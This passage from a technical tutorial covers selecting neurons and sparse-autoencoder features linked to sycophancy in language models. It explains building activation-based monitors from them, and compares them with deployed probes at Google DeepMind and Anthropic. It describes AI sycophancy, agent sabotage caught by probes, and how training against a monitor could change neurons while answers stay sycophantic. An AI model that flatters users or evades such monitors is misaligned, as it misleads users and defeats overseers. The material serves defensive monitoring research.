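To compare two rankings by matching neurons, the researcher finds the best match in run B for each of run A's top 100 neurons and counts how many of these matches are in run B's top 100. The same count for random neurons from the same layers gives a baseline. Several neurons in run A may have the same best match, so it's better to assign partners one to one. The researcher should also compute the correlations used to find matches on ordinary text instead of the sycophancy questions. On those questions, two neurons that both follow the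 label correlate because of the label, so using them to find matches would partly assume the agreement that the comparison is meant to test.

### Comparing layers and predictions instead

Comparing the layers that contain the top units takes less work. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons tend to have their best matches at a similar depth in other models, so layer numbers are roughly comparable across seeds. However, a similar pattern over layers is weak evidence that two lists agree. In Gemma 3, the keystone neurons had almost the same distribution over layers before and after tuning, although tuning had replaced many of them. A clear difference between the patterns would be more informative.

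Two models' predictions can also be compared without any matching, because both models can process the same texts. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared next-token probabilities across five seeds for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. It used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions and grows as they differ more.

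The runs became more alike, then less alike, then more alike again. They started out similar because all of them gave every token about the same probability. Between steps 16 and 256 they became more similar as they learned how common each word is. From step 256 to about step 2,000 they moved apart, while they were beginning to use context. After that they slowly became more alike again. Larger models did so faster, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. The models' overall accuracy in predicting text improved almost throughout, even while the runs were diverging. Similar performance therefore doesn't prove that two runs make the same predictions, let alone that they use equivalent neurons.

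The differences were greatest for rare tokens and for content words such as nouns and verbs. A concept that depends on rare words may therefore vary more across seeds than one that depends on common words, but Fehlauer and colleagues measured the models' outputs, not their units.

For a sycophancy ranking, the researcher can fit the regression in each of the two runs, predict the labels of the same held-out questions, and correlate the two sets of predictions. The researcher needs to correlate the actual labels first, because the two models may give in on different questions. If the labels correlate at only 0.5, a low correlation between the predictions could reflect a real difference in behaviour rather than an unreliable ranking.

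### Sparse-autoencoder features

Rankings of SAE features can also vary because the autoencoder has its own training seed. Retraining it changes the list of units even if the language model stays the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For an SAE with 131,000 features on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. The popular TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of features active at each token, depended more on the seed than an older design that penalises the total activation.

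The features that fail to reappear seem to be mostly the less important ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated, for each feature, the probability that an independently trained SAE contains a similar one. Stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually and responded mainly to rare, superficial patterns in the text. Removing rarely active features before the regression, which is already advisable for standardisation, should therefore also remove many unstable ones.

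Some unstable features still capture real structure in the activations. Suppose a concept occupies a plane. One SAE might describe the plane with features in the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and another with $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$. No feature in the first has a cosine above 0.71 with any feature in the second, so the SAEs would share no features under a strict matching rule, even though both pairs span the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues found this kind of pattern in a synthetic model, where SAEs recovered the right subspace but divided it into different features from seed to seed.

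After retraining an SAE, the researcher should compare the directions that the top features span, as well as the features themselves. After fine-tuning the language model, the researcher can also keep the old SAE, so that every feature keeps its number. Comparing rankings this way is fair only if the old SAE reconstructs the new model's activations about as well as the old model's. Otherwise, a feature may drop in the ranking because the SAE no longer fits.

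### When to reuse, re-check or refit a ranking

The following rule for the sycophancy list is an inference from these studies. It has not been tested on VIP scores.

| What changed | Do the units keep their numbers? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the model or the SAE | Yes | Reuse the list on similar texts |
| A light update after supervised fine-tuning, such as preference training | Yes | Re-check |
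| Supervised fine-tuning of a base model, or more pre-training | Yes | Refit |
| A retrained SAE | No | Refit, then compare the directions of the top features |
| A new training run | No | Refit, and treat any matched neurons as candidates only |

A re-check needs new labels, because the updated model may answer different questions correctly and change its answer under pushback on different ones. The researcher applies the old regression coefficients to the new activations on the 240 validation questions and compares the predictions with the new labels. If predicted and actual labels correlated at 0.60 before the update, the standard error is about 0.04. A new correlation of 0.57 is therefore within the expected variation, while 0.40 means the regression needs refitting. It's also worth checking that each top neuron still correlates with the label in the same direction.

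The next step is to measure the overlap between a list made from half of the training questions on the old checkpoint and a list made from the other half on the new one. If the noise ceiling is 0.60 and this overlap is 0.57, the update has made little difference. If the overlap is 0.30 but the old coefficients still predict well on the new checkpoint, the old neurons may be interchangeable with others. The old list would then still be usable for prediction, but not as a record of which neurons matter most.

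Neither number measures whether the model still uses the neurons, so anyone who plans to edit them must also repeat the patching test with matched random sets. A refit always requires this test. Patching is the slow part of the work, since the regression takes little time once the activations are on disk. If a re-check gives mixed results, refitting the regression adds almost no time, and the patching can concentrate on the neurons that entered or left the list.

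## Using the selected units in a monitor

A monitor reads activations while the model runs and raises a flag when a score computed from them passes a threshold. A ranking only orders the neurons, so the researcher still has to decide how many to read, how to combine their activations into one score, and where to set the threshold.

### From a list to a score

The order comes from the training questions. The researcher can then try several lengths, such as the top 5, 20, 100 and 500 neurons, on the 240 validation questions. The simplest score for text $i$ is a signed average of the standardised activations,

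$$S_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{top }k}\operatorname{sign}(r_j)\,z_{ij},$$

where $r_j$ is neuron $j$'s correlation with the label on the training texts. The formula needs the sign because VIP scores have none. A ridge probe on the $k$ chosen neurons may do better than equal weights if some neurons are much more informative than others.

Keeping $k$ of the coefficients from the full PLS fit and setting the rest to zero would be a mistake, because each coefficient was fitted with all the other neurons in the model. If a neuron had a large coefficient because it cancelled noise in another neuron, it only adds noise once that other neuron is removed.

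The best measure for choosing $k$ is the share of sycophantic answers the score catches at the false-alarm rate the monitor will use. AUROC covers all thresholds, including many nobody would choose. But catch rates are imprecise in small samples. If Llama gives sycophantic answers to 60 independent validation questions, a catch rate of 80% has a standard error of about five points, so it's reasonable to take the smallest $k$ whose catch rate is within five points of the best.

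A monitor that reads only a short list of attention heads may work well. Genadi and colleagues measured probe accuracy at every head and found the sycophancy signal concentrated in a few heads in the middle layers.

### Setting the threshold

To get a false-alarm rate of 2%, the researcher scores many non-sycophantic responses and sets the threshold at the 98th percentile of their scores. These responses should resemble the traffic the monitor will run on. In the sycophancy example, all the regression texts contain a wrong suggestion from the user, but most real messages contain no suggestion, so a threshold set on the regression texts could give a very different false-alarm rate in use.

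With 240 independent responses, a rate of 2% means about five false alarms, and the 95% interval runs from 0.7% to 4.8%. With 10,000 responses, the interval narrows to between 1.7% and 2.3%. Someone should also read the highest-scoring responses and remove any that are sycophantic, because they would push the threshold too high.

Another approach is to weight each type of error by how much it matters. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind did this for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on validation data, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about security. They tested on data from different distributions, so the reported errors don't depend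 on having tuned the threshold to the same kind of text.

### Why most flags can be false

Suppose the monitor checks a million responses, of which 1% are sycophantic. It catches 80% of the 10,000 sycophantic ones, which gives 8,000 true flags. It also flags 2% of the other 990,000, which gives 19,800 false ones. The precision, the share of flags that are correct, is

$$\frac{8{,}000}{8{,}000 + 19{,}800} = 29\%.$$

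The same detector looks much better on a test set where half of the responses are sycophantic.

| Share of responses that are sycophantic | True flags per million | False flags per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 800 | 19,980 | 4% |
| 1% | 8,000 | 19,800 | 29% |
| 10% | 80,000 | 18,000 | 82% |
| 50% | 400,000 | 10,000 | 98% |

A stricter threshold raises precision but catches fewer cases. If the scores of both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, reducing the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% lowers the catch rate from 80% to 42%. The monitor then raises about 4,200 true flags and 990 false ones, a precision of 81%. Under the same assumption, the detector has an AUROC of 0.98, so a detector with an excellent AUROC can still produce mostly false flags, as this one does at the 2% false-alarm rate.

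### What the monitor has to beat

The monitor should be compared with a probe on all the units, to measure how much performance is lost by using only the selected ones, and with a text-only classifier, to test whether reading activations is worthwhile. The classifier's input should be exactly the text the model has processed up to the monitored token. All the methods should run at the same false-alarm rate on the same test questions.

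A text classifier can detect sycophancy nearly as well as activation probes. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared probes with a classifier based on TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to unusual ones. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model in the running example, the text classifier reached an AUROC of 0.88 on factual questions and 0.84 on opinions, and the probes were 0.03 to 0.08 better. For Gemma-3-12B, the text classifier reached 0.97 and 0.91, and the probes were at most 0.03 better. However, these text classifiers read the finished response. A monitor that reads activations at the last token before the answer can flag sycophancy earlier, when a text classifier has only the prompt.

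*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) lists among its limitations that a sycophancy probe can also succeed by detecting agreement of any kind. The researcher can check for this by measuring AUROC only on sycophantic versus genuine agreement, taking the genuine cases from the control texts in which the user is right. The paper's best sycophancy detector was a mass-mean probe at the last token, which, like one-component PLS, uses the difference of class means.

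The model's own stated confidence is another baseline. After Llama answers, the researcher can ask it to rate its confidence that the answer is correct, and flag the answer if the rating is low. Current evidence on self-reports comes from sabotage by AI agents, which is a different behaviour. *Telling FIBS* (2026) used probes trained to recognise falsehoods and measured how many steps they flagged after an agent had begun its sabotage. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe for each agent flagged more of these steps than the agent's own report did. For the largest Qwen3.5 agent, it also flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of them than a monitor based on Kimi K3, a separate language model.

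The probe's advantage over self-reports depends on the model. In another comparison in *Telling FIBS*, both methods scored nearly perfectly for Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, but the probe scored higher for the 2-billion-parameter model. The comparison also needs to be repeated for sycophancy, because a sycophantic model may express high confidence in the answer it has just adopted.

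### Monitoring a model while it reasons

In a reasoning model's written thoughts, a monitor could look for the moment when the model gives in. Duszenko's *Sycophantic Anchors* (January 2026) locates this moment with repeated runs. The model answers science questions after a conversation in which the user shares some personal stake in the topic and suggests a wrong answer. For each sentence in its reasoning, the study generates 20 continuations from just before the sentence and 20 from just after it. The sentence's importance is

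$$\mathrm{Imp} = (\text{share correct before}) - (\text{share correct after}).$$

If 80% of continuations are correct before a sentence and 20% after it, the sentence's importance is 0.6. A sentence with an importance of at least 0.5 counts as a sycophantic anchor, and one at −0.5 or below counts as a correct-reasoning anchor. These thresholds produced 1,462 sycophantic anchors and 360 correct-reasoning anchors for a Llama-based model.

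Linear probes told the two kinds apart with a balanced accuracy of 74% to 85% in four models. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on each class, so guessing gives 50%. A separate comparison with TF-IDF used a looser importance threshold of 0.2.

| Reasoning model | Activation probe | Text classifier | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 91.9% | 76.7% | +15.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 75.2% | 72.3% | +2.9 |
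| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.0% | 74.4% | −0.4 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 67.2% | 75.9% | −8.7 |

Duszenko attributes Falcon's result to its design, which combines a transformer with Mamba, an architecture that stores information about earlier tokens in a separate internal state. The probes read only the residual stream, so they could miss a signal stored in that state.

This explanation is plausible but untested. The paper supports it by reporting that probes at layers 21, 27 and 34 scored exactly 50%, yet elsewhere it reports 79.3% for layer 34. A classifier that assigns every sentence to the same class would also score exactly 50%, so those probes may have failed to train. Probing the Mamba state directly would settle the question.

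The amount of sycophancy also matters in the two Qwen models. At an importance threshold of 0.5, their probes beat the text classifier by 5.1 points (7B) and 3.1 points (1.5B). A monitor may therefore add most when a single sentence has a large effect on the answer.

Probes reached 55% to 68% at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, and 73% to 78% by the end of the anchor sentence. Duszenko concludes that sycophancy builds up during reasoning and that the prompt does not determine it. The rise supports the claim that it builds up, but 68% for the smallest model is well above chance, so the prompt already carries some information. Anchors were most common 5 to 15% of the way through, which would leave time to restart the reasoning after the monitor flags it.

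The accuracies of both the probes and the text classifier could be too high, because the paper doesn't report keeping each conversation entirely in either the training set or the test set. All the sycophantic anchors for the Llama-based model come from about 500 conversations.

### A general method for many concepts

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, built detectors that combine all the layers of a model. In each layer, they train a predictor $f$ of the concept label from the last token's activations $\mathbf{x}$. It starts as a kernel regression, which predicts a text's label from the labels of texts with similar activations. They then compute

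$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla f(\mathbf{x}_i)\,\nabla f(\mathbf{x}_i)^\top .$$

The gradient $\nabla f$ points in the direction in which the prediction changes fastest, so the leading eigenvectors of $M$ are the directions that most affect the prediction. The next round refits the regression, measuring similarity mainly along these directions. After several rounds, the method projects each layer's activations onto the leading eigenvectors and gives the results from all layers to a second predictor. With one direction per layer, a 32-layer model gives this predictor 32 inputs.

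They tested the detectors on seven benchmarks for hallucination, harmful requests, toxicity and false statements. The table gives F1 scores for Llama-3.1-8B. F1 combines precision and the share of cases caught, and a perfect detector scores 1. The judge models received only a prompt asking them to classify the text.

| Benchmark | Best activation detector | Linear regression at both stages | Llama as judge | GPT-4o as judge |
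|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| HaluEval, general | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| FAVA (hallucination) | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| HaluEval-Wild (six query types) | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| AgentHarm | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| ToxicChat | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| TruthGen | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Detectors using Llama's activations did better than Llama's own judgements on every benchmark. GPT-4o did slightly better than the detectors on FAVA and TruthGen, but it may have had an advantage on TruthGen because earlier GPT models wrote many of the responses. On ToxicChat, a model fine-tuned for that benchmark scored 0.77, and the best detector on the larger Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.75.

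The comparison favours the activation detectors because they learned from labelled examples of the same benchmark, including its labelling conventions. The first column also reports the best of eight variants for each benchmark, chosen by test score. GPT-4o's results on the two HaluEval tasks are identical, including their error margins, so one may be a copying error. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current judge could do better.

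The small gap between the first two columns suggests that a monitor that reads selected neurons loses little by using a linear score. However, the benchmarks did not include sycophancy.

*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, the latest version of the study, appeared in *Science* in February 2026, as MIT News reported. The researchers found newer and larger models easier to steer but could not test the method on closed commercial models such as Claude, according to UC San Diego.

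### Activation probes in deployed systems

By January 2026, Google DeepMind had put probes that detect cyberattack requests into the production version of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues compared many probe designs, three of which appear below.

| Error | Linear probe, averaged over tokens | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
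| False alarms, ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed attacks, short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks, long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks disguised as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Weighted error | 6.2% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

Averaging token scores fails on long prompts because the harmless tokens outnumber the harmful ones. If 20 tokens score +5 and 9,980 score −1, the average is −0.99, almost the same as for a harmless text. The selected probe computes a weighted average within every window of 10 tokens and takes the highest of these averages. Using only the highest-scoring individual tokens can cause false alarms, and one such design flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts.

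These design choices matter more than the random seed used in training. The team trained each probe with 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation error. For a typical design, this lowered the weighted error by about 0.3 percentage points compared with the median seed. Replacing the averaged linear probe with the best design lowered it by 3.9 points.

The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a prompted language model. In the paper's results table, the best-scoring window-based probe has a weighted error of 2.5%, against 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which contradicts a statement elsewhere in the paper that this probe outperforms all the language models. Accepting the probe's clear decisions and sending only uncertain cases to Flash did better than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The saving is clear, but the gain in accuracy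 is uncertain because the error bars overlap.

Anthropic uses a similar combination against attempts to extract information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a linear probe on all traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, in a shadow deployment to measure what the system would refuse. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a second classifier, which reads the text. The system combined the scores from both and would have refused 0.05% of queries. It used about one-fortieth of the computation needed to run a text classifier on everything.

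The refusal rate puts an upper limit on false alarms. Even if every refusal had been a mistake, the false-alarm rate would have been about 0.05%, since nearly all traffic is harmless. The refusal rate doesn't measure missed attacks, so the team also paid people to attack the system. In about 1,700 hours they found one serious weakness, and no single method got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

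A probe takes little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. For a model with 46 layers of width 4,096, probing every layer takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running a separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion.

The second classifier helps most when it makes different mistakes from the probe. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. In the base-rate example, suppose a second check confirms 90% of the true flags and clears 95% of the false ones. This would leave 7,200 true flags and 990 false ones, raising precision from 29% to 88%, and the second check would run on only 2.8% of responses. If it made the same mistakes as the probe, precision would hardly improve.

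Neither laboratory reports using a short list of ranked units. Anthropic's probe uses all layers, and it performed worse with fewer. A list limited to layers 9 to 24, as in the sycophancy example, might therefore lose some of the signal, though sycophancy could differ from harmful requests in this respect.

### When an unstable ranking harms the monitor

An unstable list does little harm if the neurons that enter and leave it are interchangeable, because averages over different sets of correlated neurons can be almost identical. Instability is more harmful when noise puts irrelevant neurons on the list. Suppose each relevant neuron correlates with sycophancy at 0.3 and the neurons' errors are independent. The average of 100 relevant neurons then correlates with sycophancy at 0.95. If half of the 100 are irrelevant, the correlation falls to 0.84, and if 90 are irrelevant, it falls to 0.29.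 Real neurons share some of their errors, so the correlation would be below 0.95 even if every neuron on the list were relevant.

Two highly correlated scores can still flag different responses. If the scores are normally distributed, correlate at 0.99, and each flag their top 2%, they share only about 86% of their flags. The totals and error rates may be the same, but a person whose response falls near the threshold can get a different result. The researcher should also reset the threshold after changing the list of units, because two scores can correlate perfectly and still have different averages and spreads.

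Neurons that are interchangeable on the validation questions may not be interchangeable in use. Suppose users in the validation data always express firm opinions on topics where Llama's knowledge is weak. Neurons that detect firm wording and neurons that detect weak knowledge would then be active together. In real traffic, firm wording and weak knowledge may occur separately, and a list dominated by wording neurons would start to fail. The researcher can watch for this without labels by building two lists from separate halves of the training questions, computing both scores on live traffic, and checking whether their correlation falls.

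### What to log and test again

The intervals in the table are reasonable starting points and don't come from a published study.

| Record | When | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Average, spread and upper percentiles of the score; share flagged | Daily | Different traffic, more sycophancy or more false alarms |
| Correlation between the scores of the two lists | Daily | The lists are no longer interchangeable |
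| Errors for each dataset, subject, wording and length | Monthly, with new labels | The monitor fails on one kind of text |
| Catch rate and false alarms on a fixed reference set | After every update to the model or its software | The activations have changed |
| Overlap between the old and new top-$k$ lists | After every model update | The ranking may need refitting |

A change in the flag rate is easy to detect, but it can come from a change in either sycophancy or the false-alarm rate. In the base-rate example, the monitor flags 2.8% of responses. If it flags 4% of 10,000 responses one day, the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. Sycophancy may have risen from 1% to 2.6% of responses, or the false-alarm rate may have risen from 2% to 3.2%. Reading a random sample of the flagged responses can distinguish these cases, because about 51% of the flags would be correct in the first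 case and 20% in the second.

Missed cases are harder to find in live traffic. Only about 2,000 of the 972,200 unflagged responses are sycophantic, so a reviewer would have to read nearly 500 on average to find one. The researcher can instead run the updated model on the reference set's stored prompts and replies to see whether the model's activations have changed. The researcher should also have the updated model write new replies, because its sycophancy may now take a form that the old replies don't contain.

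The log can also provide an estimate of how common sycophancy is. If $f$ is the share of responses flagged, $a$ the false-alarm rate and $c$ the catch rate, the estimated share of sycophantic responses is

$$\frac{f-a}{c-a} = \frac{0.0278-0.02}{0.80-0.02} = 1\% .$$

The estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate $a$. If $a$ were actually 1.5%, the estimate would be 1.6%, and if $a$ were 2.5%, the estimate would be 0.4%. Comparing sycophancy between two models would therefore require measuring $a$ carefully for each.

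### What to do with a flag

A flag justifies a closer look at the response. One direct check for sycophancy is to ask the question again without the user's opinion. If Llama answers (B) after the user suggests (B) but (D) under the neutral prompt, the change is evidence of sycophancy that doesn't depend on the monitor. Repeating the neutral question a few times helps rule out random variation. Asking it once for each flagged response adds only 2.8% to the number of runs, whereas asking it for every response would double that number. The check doesn't work if the user's message also contains a good argument or new facts, because changing the answer may then be right. A person has to judge those cases.

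A flag alone is not enough evidence to treat a response as sycophantic, since 71% of the flags in the example are wrong. An unflagged response may still be unsound. Automatically replacing every flagged answer could reduce accuracy, particularly if the monitor also responds to genuine agreement. Blocking or penalising users because of a flag would be worse, because the score measures the model's activations, not the user's conduct.

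Training a model to produce fewer flags is also risky, because it could lower the score by changing the monitored neurons while leaving the answers as sycophantic as before. A developer who uses the flags in training needs to judge improvement by the answers themselves, for instance by measuring how often the model still switches from (D) to (B).
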